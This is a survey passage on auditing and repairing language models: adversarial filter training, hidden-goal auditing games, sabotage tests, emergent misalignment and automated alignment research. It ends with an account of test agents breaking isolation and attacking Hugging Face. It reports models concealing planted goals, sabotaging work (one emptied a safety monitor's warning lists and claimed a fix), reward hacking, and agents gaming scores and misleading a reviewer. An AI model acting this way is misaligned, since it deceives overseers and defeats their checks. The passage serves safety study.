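In Ziegler, Nix and colleagues' *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), people used explanations to find a text filter's failures, which the researchers then used to train the filter further. The researchers worked with Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory. One language model continued short passages of fiction, and the filter, a second model, had to block every continuation in which somebody got hurt. The task stood in for uses of AI in which a single failure could be catastrophic.

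Contractors took the part of safety auditors and searched for passages that described an injury but got past the filter. For some of the searches they had a tool that marked the words with the most influence on the filter's score and suggested replacements. The researchers added the finds to the training data, retrained the filter and measured how long contractors took, on average, to find another failure:

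| Search | Original filter | Retrained filter |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Retraining roughly doubled the time it took to find failures. The tool cut that time by 35 per cent for the original filter and by 41 per cent for the retrained one, so it remained useful as failures became harder to find. But the tool both marked words and suggested replacements, and it is unclear from these times how much the marked words helped. The training data also included automatically reworded examples and failures that people had found without the tool. The doubling therefore resulted from the whole procedure, not from the explanations alone.

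Many failures remained. If one person takes 26 minutes to find each missed injury, ten people searching for eight hours would find about 185, compared with about 370 at the original rate. That is a real improvement, but the filter is still unreliable against anyone trying to defeat it.

Retraining did not change the filter's performance on ordinary passages, where failures were already so rare that a reviewer would have had to read a great many passages to find one. The time people take to find a failure is a more sensitive measure in such cases, because they can look where they expect the model to be weak. But it also depends on their skill, their tools and how hard they try. A longer search can mean that few failures are left, or that the remaining ones are of a kind the searchers haven't considered. The researchers had also trained the filter on the same kinds of search they used to test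 it, so retraining may not lengthen other kinds of search.

The researchers found that they could make the filter very strict without making the stories much worse. The strict filter serves the same purpose as the detector for damaged traffic signs, since a needless refusal does less harm than a missed danger. Needless refusals do even less harm here because the language model can write another continuation, while a car still has to respond to the sign in front of it.

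Ziegler and colleagues ran the only one of the three experiments that completed the debugging loop with people searching for failures. They used the failures people found to change the model, then tested whether it had become harder to defeat. The traffic-sign heatmaps could at most have helped engineers choose between networks, and the robot's explanations helped people work out how to rescue a single run.

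Developers have since measured search time on a much larger scale. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic built to stop a language model from giving out dangerous information. Testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an early version. None found a single method that got the model to answer most of the forbidden questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. This figure isn't comparable with the 26 minutes in Ziegler and colleagues' study, because the contractors in that study needed only one passage to succeed. Anthropic's filters learned from examples that language models generated according to written rules, not from failures that people found with the help of an explanation.

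## Language models with planted hidden goals

The contractors who attacked the text filter knew which failure to look for because the filter had only one task, but an auditor of a general-purpose language model often doesn't. The model might favour one company's products or one country's interests, and only in certain conversations.

Researchers run auditing games to test whether auditors can discover a hidden goal. One team trains a model to pursue a goal and keep it secret, and a second team investigates the model without knowing the goal. Tests with planted faults in image classifiers work the same way, except that a language model can also answer questions about itself, and its answers may be false.

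### The 2025 auditing game

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The hidden goal was a form of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores a model's answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of human auditors found it. That is encouraging, but four teams are too few for a reliable success rate. The same people can't play again because they know the answer, and expert auditors are hard to recruit in large numbers.

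Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, got round this by giving the game to AI agents, which are language models that use tools and choose their own next steps. Its July 2025 paper, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, describes an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data by meaning and inspect its internal activity. In one run, the internal evidence suggested that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent then tested and confirmed this. Anthropic reports that the data search and the internal tools were key to winning.

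A single agent found the hidden goal in 13 per cent of runs. It tended to fixate on early hypotheses, so Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42 per cent. More attempts alone could explain the increase, since four independent runs would include at least one success 43 per cent of the time, although someone would still have to recognise the right answer. Anthropic had developed the agent on the same game, so it may do worse on an unfamiliar one.

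### Fifty-six models and a small AI auditor

AuditBench contains 56 test models. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a publicly available language model, with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost every conversation. Others appear only in certain situations. One is a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another is giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers while treating everybody else normally.

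Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour. They trained others on 40,000 invented documents about a fictional model, PRISM-4, whose testers had observed the behaviour. During the audits, every model's instructions identified it as PRISM-4. The models also received further training, either milder or stronger, not to admit their behaviour when asked.

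Sheshadri and colleagues found that the stronger form of this concealment training made models confess less often. The confession rate fell from about 51 per cent of test prompts to about 2 per cent for models that had learned from documents, and from about 9 per cent to about 1 per cent for those that had learned from conversations.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small AI model. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and 12 of the 13 configurations gave it one further tool. At the end of a run it named up to ten possible behaviours, and another language model counted the run as a success if any of them matched. With 16 runs on each model, every configuration had 896 runs. These are some of the results:

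| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with prompts from a second model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with prompts from a second model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with prompts from a second model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three, with the agent's own prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

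The three most successful tools are black-box tools, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. Text completion drops the chat format, so the model continues a piece of text. User sampling makes the model write the user's next message. Prefilling sets the opening words of the model's answer. These tools helped the agent when a second model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and the tool returned all the results, but not when the agent wrote its own prompts.

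User sampling, for example, exposed the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers. When the tool had the model write users' messages, the model wrote as people who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies. It identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on a model trained on documents and 14 of 16 on one trained on conversations. It rarely identified the behaviour when it could only chat with the model.

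The 58 per cent figure needs some caution, because an agent that names ten behaviours and gets one right has also produced nine false leads, and a real auditor has no answer key to tell them apart. Success also varied widely with the type of training. Text completion reached 86.6 and 82.6 per cent on the two groups of models trained on documents, which implies an average of about 31 per cent for the models trained on conversations. The tool prompts a model for the kind of raw text it learned from, and the documents described the fault, which would not be the case for a fault that arose by accident.

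### Reading the model's internal activity

Five of the tools were white-box, meaning they read or change a model's internal activity. One listed the sparse autoencoder features most active on 50 general prompts. Another used an activation oracle, a separate language model that describes internal activity in words. A third, the logit lens, translated the activity partway through the network into the words the model would output if it stopped there. The other two were steering tools, which added a fixed direction to the activity and showed the agent the model's answers with and without it. One direction was meant to make the model more honest, and the other to imitate the effect of prefilling.

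On average, these tools helped with only one of the four groups of models:

| Training that planted the behaviour | Concealment training | Success with white-box tools, compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | Up from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Milder | Almost unchanged |
| Documents | Stronger | Down 3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | Down 3.8 points |

The gains and losses almost cancel out, but honesty steering accounts for much of the poor result. Together, the other four tools are about three points ahead of chat alone.

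Some tools also had large effects that don't show in the averages. One planted behaviour was scepticism towards specific laws on AI. With chat alone, the agent identified it in one of 16 runs on the version trained on documents with milder concealment. With the sparse autoencoder features, it succeeded in eight, because features about governance and regulation led it to ask about AI policy. This shows that an internal explanation can point an auditor towards a fault nobody has told her about. But the agent succeeded in 14 runs with the activation oracle, and in 15 each with text completion and prefilling, both using prompts from a second model.

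None of the 12 tools helped much in auditing the models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger concealment training. Nine lowered the success rate, and none raised it by more than 2.1 points. These models confess least, so they may be the best stand-ins for a model that hides a goal well. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that nobody knows which kind of training best reproduces the difficulty of auditing future models.

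Better tools may change this ranking. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a new honesty-steering tool, which the researchers tested on the AuditBench models trained on documents. The agent found the behaviour in 83 to 91 per cent of runs with the new tool, 42 to 44 per cent without steering, and 35 to 39 per cent with the original honesty tool. The researchers were testing their own method on the easier half of the benchmark, but the large gain suggests that the original tool was a poor test of steering.

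Internal features can also directly reveal a planted goal. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), researchers trained models to promote odd causes, including an invented dessert brand called Lunaria Mousse. A program then ranked internal features by how differently they responded to transcripts that showed the goal and to harmless ones. In all six runs, the feature for the planted goal ranked first, and the texts that activated it most strongly included phrases such as "signature mousse cakes". However, an auditor using this method needs transcripts that already show the goal, and finding them is much of the work of an audit.

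### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. In one test, they showed a tool's output to a language model that knew the planted behaviour and asked whether the output was strong evidence of it. Tools that did well on such tests often gave the agent little help. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and found three causes.

The agent often used helpful tools poorly or not at all. It never used text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. When it had prefilling, it often forced the model to begin with words the model would probably have chosen anyway. Having a second model write the prompts largely solved this problem, which is why the same tools worked much better with that setup.

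Other tools distracted the agents. Under honesty steering, models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agents followed these false leads. Agents that read summaries of automated test conversations questioned the model only about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of these agents spent their questions on ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which was not among the planted behaviours. The summaries helped agents detect models that defer to users' mistakes, in 41 of 64 runs compared with 17 without them. But agents with the summaries identified models biased towards animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 without them.

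The agent also failed to turn good evidence into the right hypothesis. One model wrote programs that passed particular tests without solving the problem. For this model, the sparse autoencoder tool listed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. That is a strong hint to someone who knows the answer, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. In another case, the summaries described a model whose enthusiasm grew as the conversation went on, and the agent mistook this for flattery.

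A test in which the judge knows the fault therefore overstates how much a tool will help an auditor who doesn't. Similarly, in the dog-classifier experiment, only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the faulty model.

### What people add

Sheshadri and colleagues did not test the 13 configurations with human auditors, so their ranking of tools may not hold for people. Neglecting a tool is probably the weakness most specific to a small AI model, and the researchers expect that more capable agents may narrow the gap. Distraction and wrong hypotheses are more likely to affect people too. For instance, some of the practitioners who debugged image classifiers misread explanations and identified the wrong bugs. Anthropic similarly reports that its 2025 agents shared some failings with human auditors but also lost track of long investigations in ways that a person wouldn't.

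A later game tested a person and an auditing agent together. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic and prepared two harmless versions for comparison. The agent held about 2,100 test conversations, scored them and wrote reports. Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

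Bowman sorted all five correctly, whereas the agent's reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had found clear evidence against the other two and nearly always flagged it in its summaries of individual conversations. But it lost this evidence when it combined thousands of conversations, many of which showed minor misbehaviour. Bowman recovered the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations. In one, the model's chain of thought contained the phrase "hidden goal to sabotage Anthropic". In another, a model that was supposed to repair a crashing safety monitor emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs and reported that the problem was fixed.

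So a person can supply the judgement that an agent lacks, at least when the evidence is plain. The result comes from one auditor in one game, and random guessing would have a 1 in 32 chance of sorting all five models correctly. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they did. They expect that a model whose sabotage looked like honest mistakes would be much harder to catch, because no single conversation would prove sabotage.

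Treutlein and colleagues also warn that a real saboteur's written reasoning may reveal less. Their models had learned from examples produced under an instruction to commit sabotage, which may have made them unusually ready to state the goal. This readiness probably didn't change the result of this game, since Bowman found explicit acts of sabotage by all three models.

### Faults that nobody planted

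An auditing game prepares auditors for real faults only if planted goals resemble the faults that arise in ordinary training. Planted goals may be easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point to evidence that brief extra training changes a small, readable part of a model, while an accidental fault may be spread more widely. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) adds that no existing test model reliably evades audits strategically. The AuditBench models have learned not to confess, but this doesn't depend on recognising when they are being tested. A more capable model might recognise audits and misbehave only in real use.

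Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, built five small models that come closer to this. Each misbehaved, for example by leaving out an obvious danger, only when its instructions indicated that nobody would review its answers. For each one, they trained a sound counterpart that never misbehaved. They then tried ten attacks, five that planted text at the start of the model's answer (prefilling) and five that had it play another character. The faulty and sound models gave answers that suggested a hidden fault at indistinguishable rates. Simple prefilling, which underlies one of AuditBench's most successful tools, therefore did not help identify the faulty models.

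The researchers tried another approach, which is to train the model briefly on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour while adjusting only a small random share of its trainable parameters. A model that already has the behaviour should pick it up more easily. They measure this with a ratio:

recovered elicitability = behaviour score after limited training / behaviour score after full training

If full training brings the score to 50 and limited training brings it to 32, the ratio is 0.64. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a publicly available model, had this ratio when the researchers trained 5 per cent of its parameters on examples of falsely claiming to have run code. Nobody had planted this fault. An earlier large search had found prompts that triggered it, but none that made the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs, and the ratio for both of those behaviours was zero. The method also singled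 out Gemma3-27b-it, another publicly available model, which tends to express distress in long conversations.

This result is useful evidence that an auditing method can detect faults that nobody planted. But the auditor has to suspect the behaviour and supply examples of it, as with TCAV, and the result doesn't show when the behaviour occurs. Kane and colleagues have not established how often the method misses a fault or raises a false alarm.

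Developers also audit their own models before release. Anthropic used auditing agents on the Claude 4 models and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and described the results in system cards, the test reports that accompany new models. One of these agents had found seven of ten planted behaviours in tests. In Claude 4, it found tendencies nobody had planted, including a drift towards what Anthropic calls "spiritual bliss". In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their alignment tests on each other's public models. A year later, Anthropic published four case studies in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels used to monitor AI and coached whistleblowers.

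Kane and colleagues cite 2026 reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as further examples of pre-release audits. They write that such audits typically involve prompting a model and observing its answers. These audits find real faults but cannot produce a success rate like AuditBench's, because nobody knows how many faults they missed.

### Diagnosis without repair

In all these games, the auditor's task ends when she names the goal or identifies the faulty model. Nobody has to remove the goal, for instance by disabling the internal features behind it, or check whether removing it makes the model safer.

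A model can correctly report its hidden goal and still pursue it. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then truthfully reported whether the answer was right. They then gave it long tasks with a secret second aim, such as booking only one airline's flights even though they cost far more. When questioned, the original model never admitted to a secret aim (an F1 score of 0), while the retrained model almost always did (0.98). But the retrained model pursued the secret aims about as often as the original. Li and colleagues put these aims in the model's instructions, so the result may not extend to goals a model acquires in training.

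Sheshadri and colleagues repaired only one fault, and it was accidental. When they scanned 11,060 of the agent's transcripts for behaviour they had not planted, they found that some models finished an answer and then wrote the user's reply. This happened in 2,240 transcripts, all but five of them from models with the stronger concealment training. They found that, on average, 11.2 per cent of the examples in the data for that training had a user's message in place of the model's answer.

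They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated their experiments. In the worst-affected model, the share of responses flagged for this fault fell from 66.3 to 0.6 per cent, and the remaining cases were false alarms. They had found the fault, fixed it and tested the fix, but their evidence came from conversations and training data rather than from tools that read a model's internals. The repair was unusually simple because the faulty examples were easy to recognise once someone looked. If a model acquires a hidden goal from examples that all look acceptable, its developers will have no obvious errors to correct.

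## Removing faulty internal features from a language model

When the training examples contain no visible errors, developers can try to repair the model's internal features instead. The auditing agents used sparse autoencoder features as clues to a planted goal. A developer can also switch off such a feature and test whether the fault disappears.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tested the removal of faulty features on a classifier that inferred people's professions from their biographies. They trained it only on male professors and female nurses, so it could get every answer right by using gender instead of profession. Besides raising a fairness problem, this setup was a worst case for any shortcut, because the labels gave the classifier no way to tell which signal was the right one.

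### Sorting relevant features from irrelevant ones

The classifier used Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to process each biography. A final layer of weights then used the model's average internal activity to label the biography "professor" or "nurse".

To correct the classifier, the researchers used a procedure called SHIFT. They first estimated how much each feature contributed to the classifier's answers on the training biographies, and found 67 with a large enough effect to examine. For each one, they read the passages of ordinary text that activated it most strongly and the words whose probabilities changed most when they switched it off. One feature responded to female-related words and raised the probability of others, such as "husband" and "née". They judged this feature and 54 others irrelevant to a person's profession. They set these 55 to zero and kept the rest, including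 one that responded to "RN" and "nurse". As an optional last step, they retrained the final layer on the same biased biographies.

They tested the result on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. On this balanced set, the predictions of a classifier that ignores gender should match gender about half the time.

| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Agreement with gender | Accuracy on the worst group |
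|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After reviewers removed 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After removal and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| After a program with gender labels removed 55 features | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| After a program with gender labels removed 55 neurons | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Baseline trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

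Without any balanced training data, the corrected classifier matched the baseline's overall accuracy and came close to its accuracy on the worst group. Retraining on biased data could have led the classifier to infer gender again from the remaining features, as the pneumonia model might have recovered the effect of asthma from wheezing. Instead, its predictions matched gender slightly less often after retraining, which suggests that the reviewers had removed most of the features that revealed gender.

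People could make these judgements because they could understand the features. Marks and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to rate how interpretable features and neurons were, from 0 to 100. The most influential features for this task averaged 81.5, while the most influential neurons averaged 36.0. Marks and colleagues gave up on a version of SHIFT that used neurons because they could understand almost none of them.

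The reviewers had planted the fault themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that someone unaware of it would have picked the same 55 features. The autoencoders also left between 1 and 15 per cent of the variation in the model's activity unexplained, and reviewers would have no feature to read for a fault in that part.

### Deleting the words instead

A critique on the AI Alignment Forum, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, argues that the task was too easy to validate the method. A biography mostly reveals gender through particular words, such as "she" or a first name, which anyone can delete from the training text. When the critics deleted them, using a different language model, a classifier trained on biased biographies reached 92.7 per cent accuracy on balanced ones, compared with 89 per cent for a classifier trained on balanced biographies. The figures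 come from a single random seed, so the difference means little, but deleting words clearly worked about as well as using balanced data.

So removing this fault did not require internal features. SHIFT may still have an advantage over deleting words when nobody has noticed the shortcut, because a reviewer might find it in a list of features. She can't delete the words behind a shortcut she doesn't know about. Testing this would take reviewers who don't know the fault, and a fault that isn't visible in single words.

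### A persona behind broad misbehaviour

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a narrow set of examples of computer code with security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this spread of bad behaviour emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. They asked each model 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and counted answers that showed an intent to harm or control people or that promoted illegal or unethical acts. GPT-4o gave no such answers before fine-tuning. They made up 17.7 per cent of its answers after fine-tuning on insecure code and 61.5 per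 cent after fine-tuning on subtly wrong health advice.

To find the cause, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They ranked the features by how much more active they became after fine-tuning, then steered the models by adding or subtracting each of the top 1,000.

The feature with the strongest effect responded most, in ordinary text, to quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o raised the misalignment score from zero to 57 per cent, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misbehaviour. The researchers suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters, including villains, from its initial training data, and that training on bad advice then strengthens its tendency to imitate villains who would give such advice, including their other bad behaviour.

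The model's written reasoning gave some independent support for this account. When the researchers rewarded a version of o3-mini for writing insecure code, it occasionally described itself in its chain of thought as having a "bad boy persona".

Repairing the model was much simpler than diagnosing it. The researchers took the model they had trained on insecure code and trained it briefly on correct examples, four at a time. Training on 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score from 17.7 to 0.1 per cent. Using 120 examples of correct health advice instead reduced the score to 0.9 per cent, although the original fault had nothing to do with health.

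The model repaired with health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. Unrelated good examples had mostly stopped the misbehaviour from spreading, but left more of the original fault in place. On a wider set of tests, both repairs reduced every kind of misbehaviour, but some kinds had not returned to their original level by the end of training. A developer who checked only the 44 questions would have overestimated how complete the repair was.

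### Restoring the assistant

The first search covered only features that fine-tuning had strengthened. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, from December 2025, describes a search for features that fine-tuning had weakened. The feature that weakened most normally responds to the marker that opens the assistant's turn in a conversation. Steering the model with this feature made answers clearer, more neutral and more practical, and the researchers called it the "assistant persona".

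Strengthening this feature brought the misalignment score below 1 per cent in every misaligned model the researchers tested. It made fewer than 1 per cent of answers incoherent, whereas strengthening any of the other features that reduced misalignment made the models less coherent. When the researchers suppressed the weakened features in the original model, many caused little misalignment. OpenAI therefore regards them as protective and the toxic persona as a cause of misbehaviour.

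A reviewer who looks only for bad features to remove would miss this repair. But the misalignment score counts malicious answers, so it doesn't measure whether the models also stopped giving the wrong advice they had learned to give.

### Comparing good and bad answers

Ranking features by how much their activity changes requires a sound version of the model for comparison, and the features that change most may not be the ones that cause the fault. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes a method that needs only the faulty model. The researchers give the model the same prompt repeatedly until it has produced both a good and a bad answer, then estimate how much each feature contributed to each answer.

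The exact test would be to set a feature to its average activity and see whether the bad answer became less likely. With about two million features, that would take about two million runs for every answer. The researchers estimate the result from a single calculation instead:

contribution = −gradient × (activity in this prompt − average activity)

The gradient measures how quickly the loss rises as the feature becomes more active, and the loss is higher when the model is less likely to give the answer. A feature therefore scores high if it is unusually active and its activity makes the answer more likely.

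Suppose a feature has an activity of 3 at one word of the prompt and 1 on average. The gradient of the loss is −0.4 for the bad answer and 0.1 for the good one. The feature contributes 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 to the bad answer and −0.1 × 2 = −0.2 to the good one. If the loss is minus the logarithm of the answer's probability, setting the feature to its average would make the bad answer about 0.45 times as likely and the good answer about 1.22 times as likely. The feature's score is the difference between the two contributions, 1.0. The researchers average these scores over the words of the prompt and over many pairs of answers, which cancels out features that matter equally to both answers.

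The estimate assumes that the gradient stays the same between the actual activity and the average, so it can be badly wrong where a small change has no effect but a large one would. Marks and colleagues used a slower version that adds up gradients at ten points along the way. Dupre la Tour and Mossing kept the simple version and checked the 100 highest-scoring features by steering.

They applied the method to a model trained on inaccurate health information, using 35 pairs of answers, and to a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have, using 148 pairs. In both cases, they compared the 100 features the method selected with the 100 whose activity changed most. More of the selected features could steer the model towards or away from the fault, and their average effect was larger.

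The same feature, which the researchers called "provocative", ranked first for both faults. It responded to emotionally charged political writing. Adding it to well-behaved models increased misaligned answers by 53 per cent and undesirable endorsements by 40 per cent, the largest increases of any feature tested.

If the two faults share a cause, one change might reduce both. But removing the provocative feature is risky, because a model probably relies on it to summarise an angry speech or write a convincing villain. An auditor would have to test such tasks before switching the feature off. Dupre la Tour and Mossing report its effect on the two faults but not on ordinary writing.

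### Removing a concept during training

Steering works only while someone keeps adding or subtracting the feature. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses features to change what the model learns. Developers identify directions in the model's activity that represent unwanted concepts and remove them throughout fine-tuning, so the model has to learn the task without them. After fine-tuning, the model runs normally, with nothing removed. Casademunt and colleagues reported that the method cut misaligned answers about tenfold without changing the training data or making the model worse at the task it was learning.

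The method resembles the penalty that made the leaf classifier ignore the agar. It depends just as much on someone recognising the wrong reason, and it has to be applied before or during the training that causes the fault.

### What the features added

The repair with 120 good examples didn't use the model's internal features. A developer who noticed the malicious answers could have tried it without knowing anything about personas, so its success isn't evidence that explanations help people repair models.

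The features were more useful as a warning. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples in different proportions and found that the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when 5 per cent of the examples were incorrect, although the models still scored zero for misalignment. Clear misbehaviour appeared when 25 per cent of the health advice examples or 75 per cent of the code examples were incorrect. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, although that model scored zero on the 44 questions. A developer who monitored the feature could have inspected the data before the fault was visible in the model's answers.

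By then, however, the researchers knew which feature to watch. To test whether they could have found it without knowing the fault, they ranked features by their activity on the training data alone. The toxic persona feature and three features for sarcastic characters were among the top 100, a list short enough for a person to read. But to test which of the 100 caused misbehaviour, the researchers needed questions that already brought it out.

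### Are simpler methods better?

In January 2025, *AxBench* compared ways of steering language models and found that even simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders. Orgad and colleagues cite it as evidence that prompting and fine-tuning often work better than methods that rely on a model's internals. They argue that researchers working on explanations should have to show that their corrections outperform both alternatives and leave the model's other abilities intact. They consider targeted repair one of the most promising uses of this research, but not yet fully practical.

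*Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders did poorly in earlier comparisons because their features were badly labelled. Those comparisons chose features by their descriptions on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue. When the researchers labelled features differently, sparse autoencoders performed about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. The researchers still don't consider sparse autoencoders a complete solution.

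This substantial correction matters particularly to reviewers, because a reviewer who relies on a wrong label may switch off a harmless feature and keep the harmful one. But when the methods perform equally well, a developer who already knows what she wants to change has little reason to prefer the more complicated one. The case for using features is stronger when she doesn't know what to change, but steering benchmarks don't test this because they specify the concept in advance. AuditBench did test discovery, and black-box tools were more successful on average.

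### Automated repair and human proposals

If fixing a known fault mainly requires the right training data, an AI agent may be able to find that data by trial and error. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave this task to agents built on Claude Opus 4.8. The ten target faults included deception, flattery, invented facts and obedience to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests.

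For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and proposed a method in a short paper before seeing any results. After a second model approved the code, the agent trained a small, publicly available model for about half an hour. A separate program then tested the model on three to five benchmarks and shared the score with all five agents. The agents could not use test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

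For each benchmark, the program calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The program combined the benchmark results with a geometric mean, which multiplies n fractions and takes the nth root. A method that closes 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 of the gap on three benchmarks scores 0.27, while an ordinary average would give 0.33. If it closed none of the gap on the third, it would score zero. The program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

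The agents improved on all ten faults. For each fault, the top method also produced a model that beat the original on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In automated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, models changed with these methods did better than the originals in almost every comparison.

Few of these methods depended on an explanation of the model's internals. Of those used against flattery, 98 per cent trained the model on its own answers that didn't flatter. To counter jailbreaks, however, the agents combined training with a change to the internal direction that governs refusals, an idea they took from published research.

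Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to propose methods. Each had at least a year's experience and had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. They could spend up to eight hours on each idea and submitted 30, covering seven of the faults. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass the human idea. For three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero while preserving the model's other abilities.

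Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents learned from every result, while the people never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them. The winning automated method was also the best of roughly 150, so its score probably includes some luck. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score would typically be about 5 points too high. Chen and colleagues add that their participants may not represent the strongest researchers, who might have more time and resources in a leading laboratory. They conclude that people should choose or build the benchmarks, agents should search for promising methods, and people should then refine those methods.

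In a further test, 30 new runs began with a human idea and 30 began without one, and the two groups performed about equally well. This suggests that, for these faults, the agents didn't need a person to choose a starting point. It doesn't mean that human ideas were worthless, because the agents in both groups had read the same research.

A monitor read the records of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' chains of thought, and found cheating in 39. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. One agent called this "just a lottery" in its reasoning. In eight, an agent tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposal. None of the 39 became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

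In a more realistic trial, Claude Sonnet 5 was used to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set contained about 2,400 examples and raised the early version's safety score to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 had optimised for this score, which covers only the ten faults, so the two versions of Opus 4.8 may differ more in ways the score doesn't measure.

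*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated safety research could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Chen and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing faults that existing benchmarks can measure. New or very rare faults have no such benchmark, so the agents have no score to improve until someone finds the fault and writes a test for it.

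## Outside investigators read AI agents' reasoning after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test on AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No benchmark existed for a fault like this, so people had to work out what had gone wrong from the records.

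OpenAI brought in two outside groups to study the agents' behaviour: METR, a nonprofit that tests whether advanced AI systems could cause catastrophes, and Redwood Research, the laboratory involved in the text-filter experiments. Their joint report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), appeared on 26 August. It shows how much auditors can learn from chains of thought after a real failure, and how far this depends on what the developer lets them see.

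### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between late July and mid-August. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

The investigators had agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the test itself contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI had requested the last question. The other six closely resemble questions METR had already proposed for such investigations.

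The investigators worked mainly from more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and from about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and raw chain of thought. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

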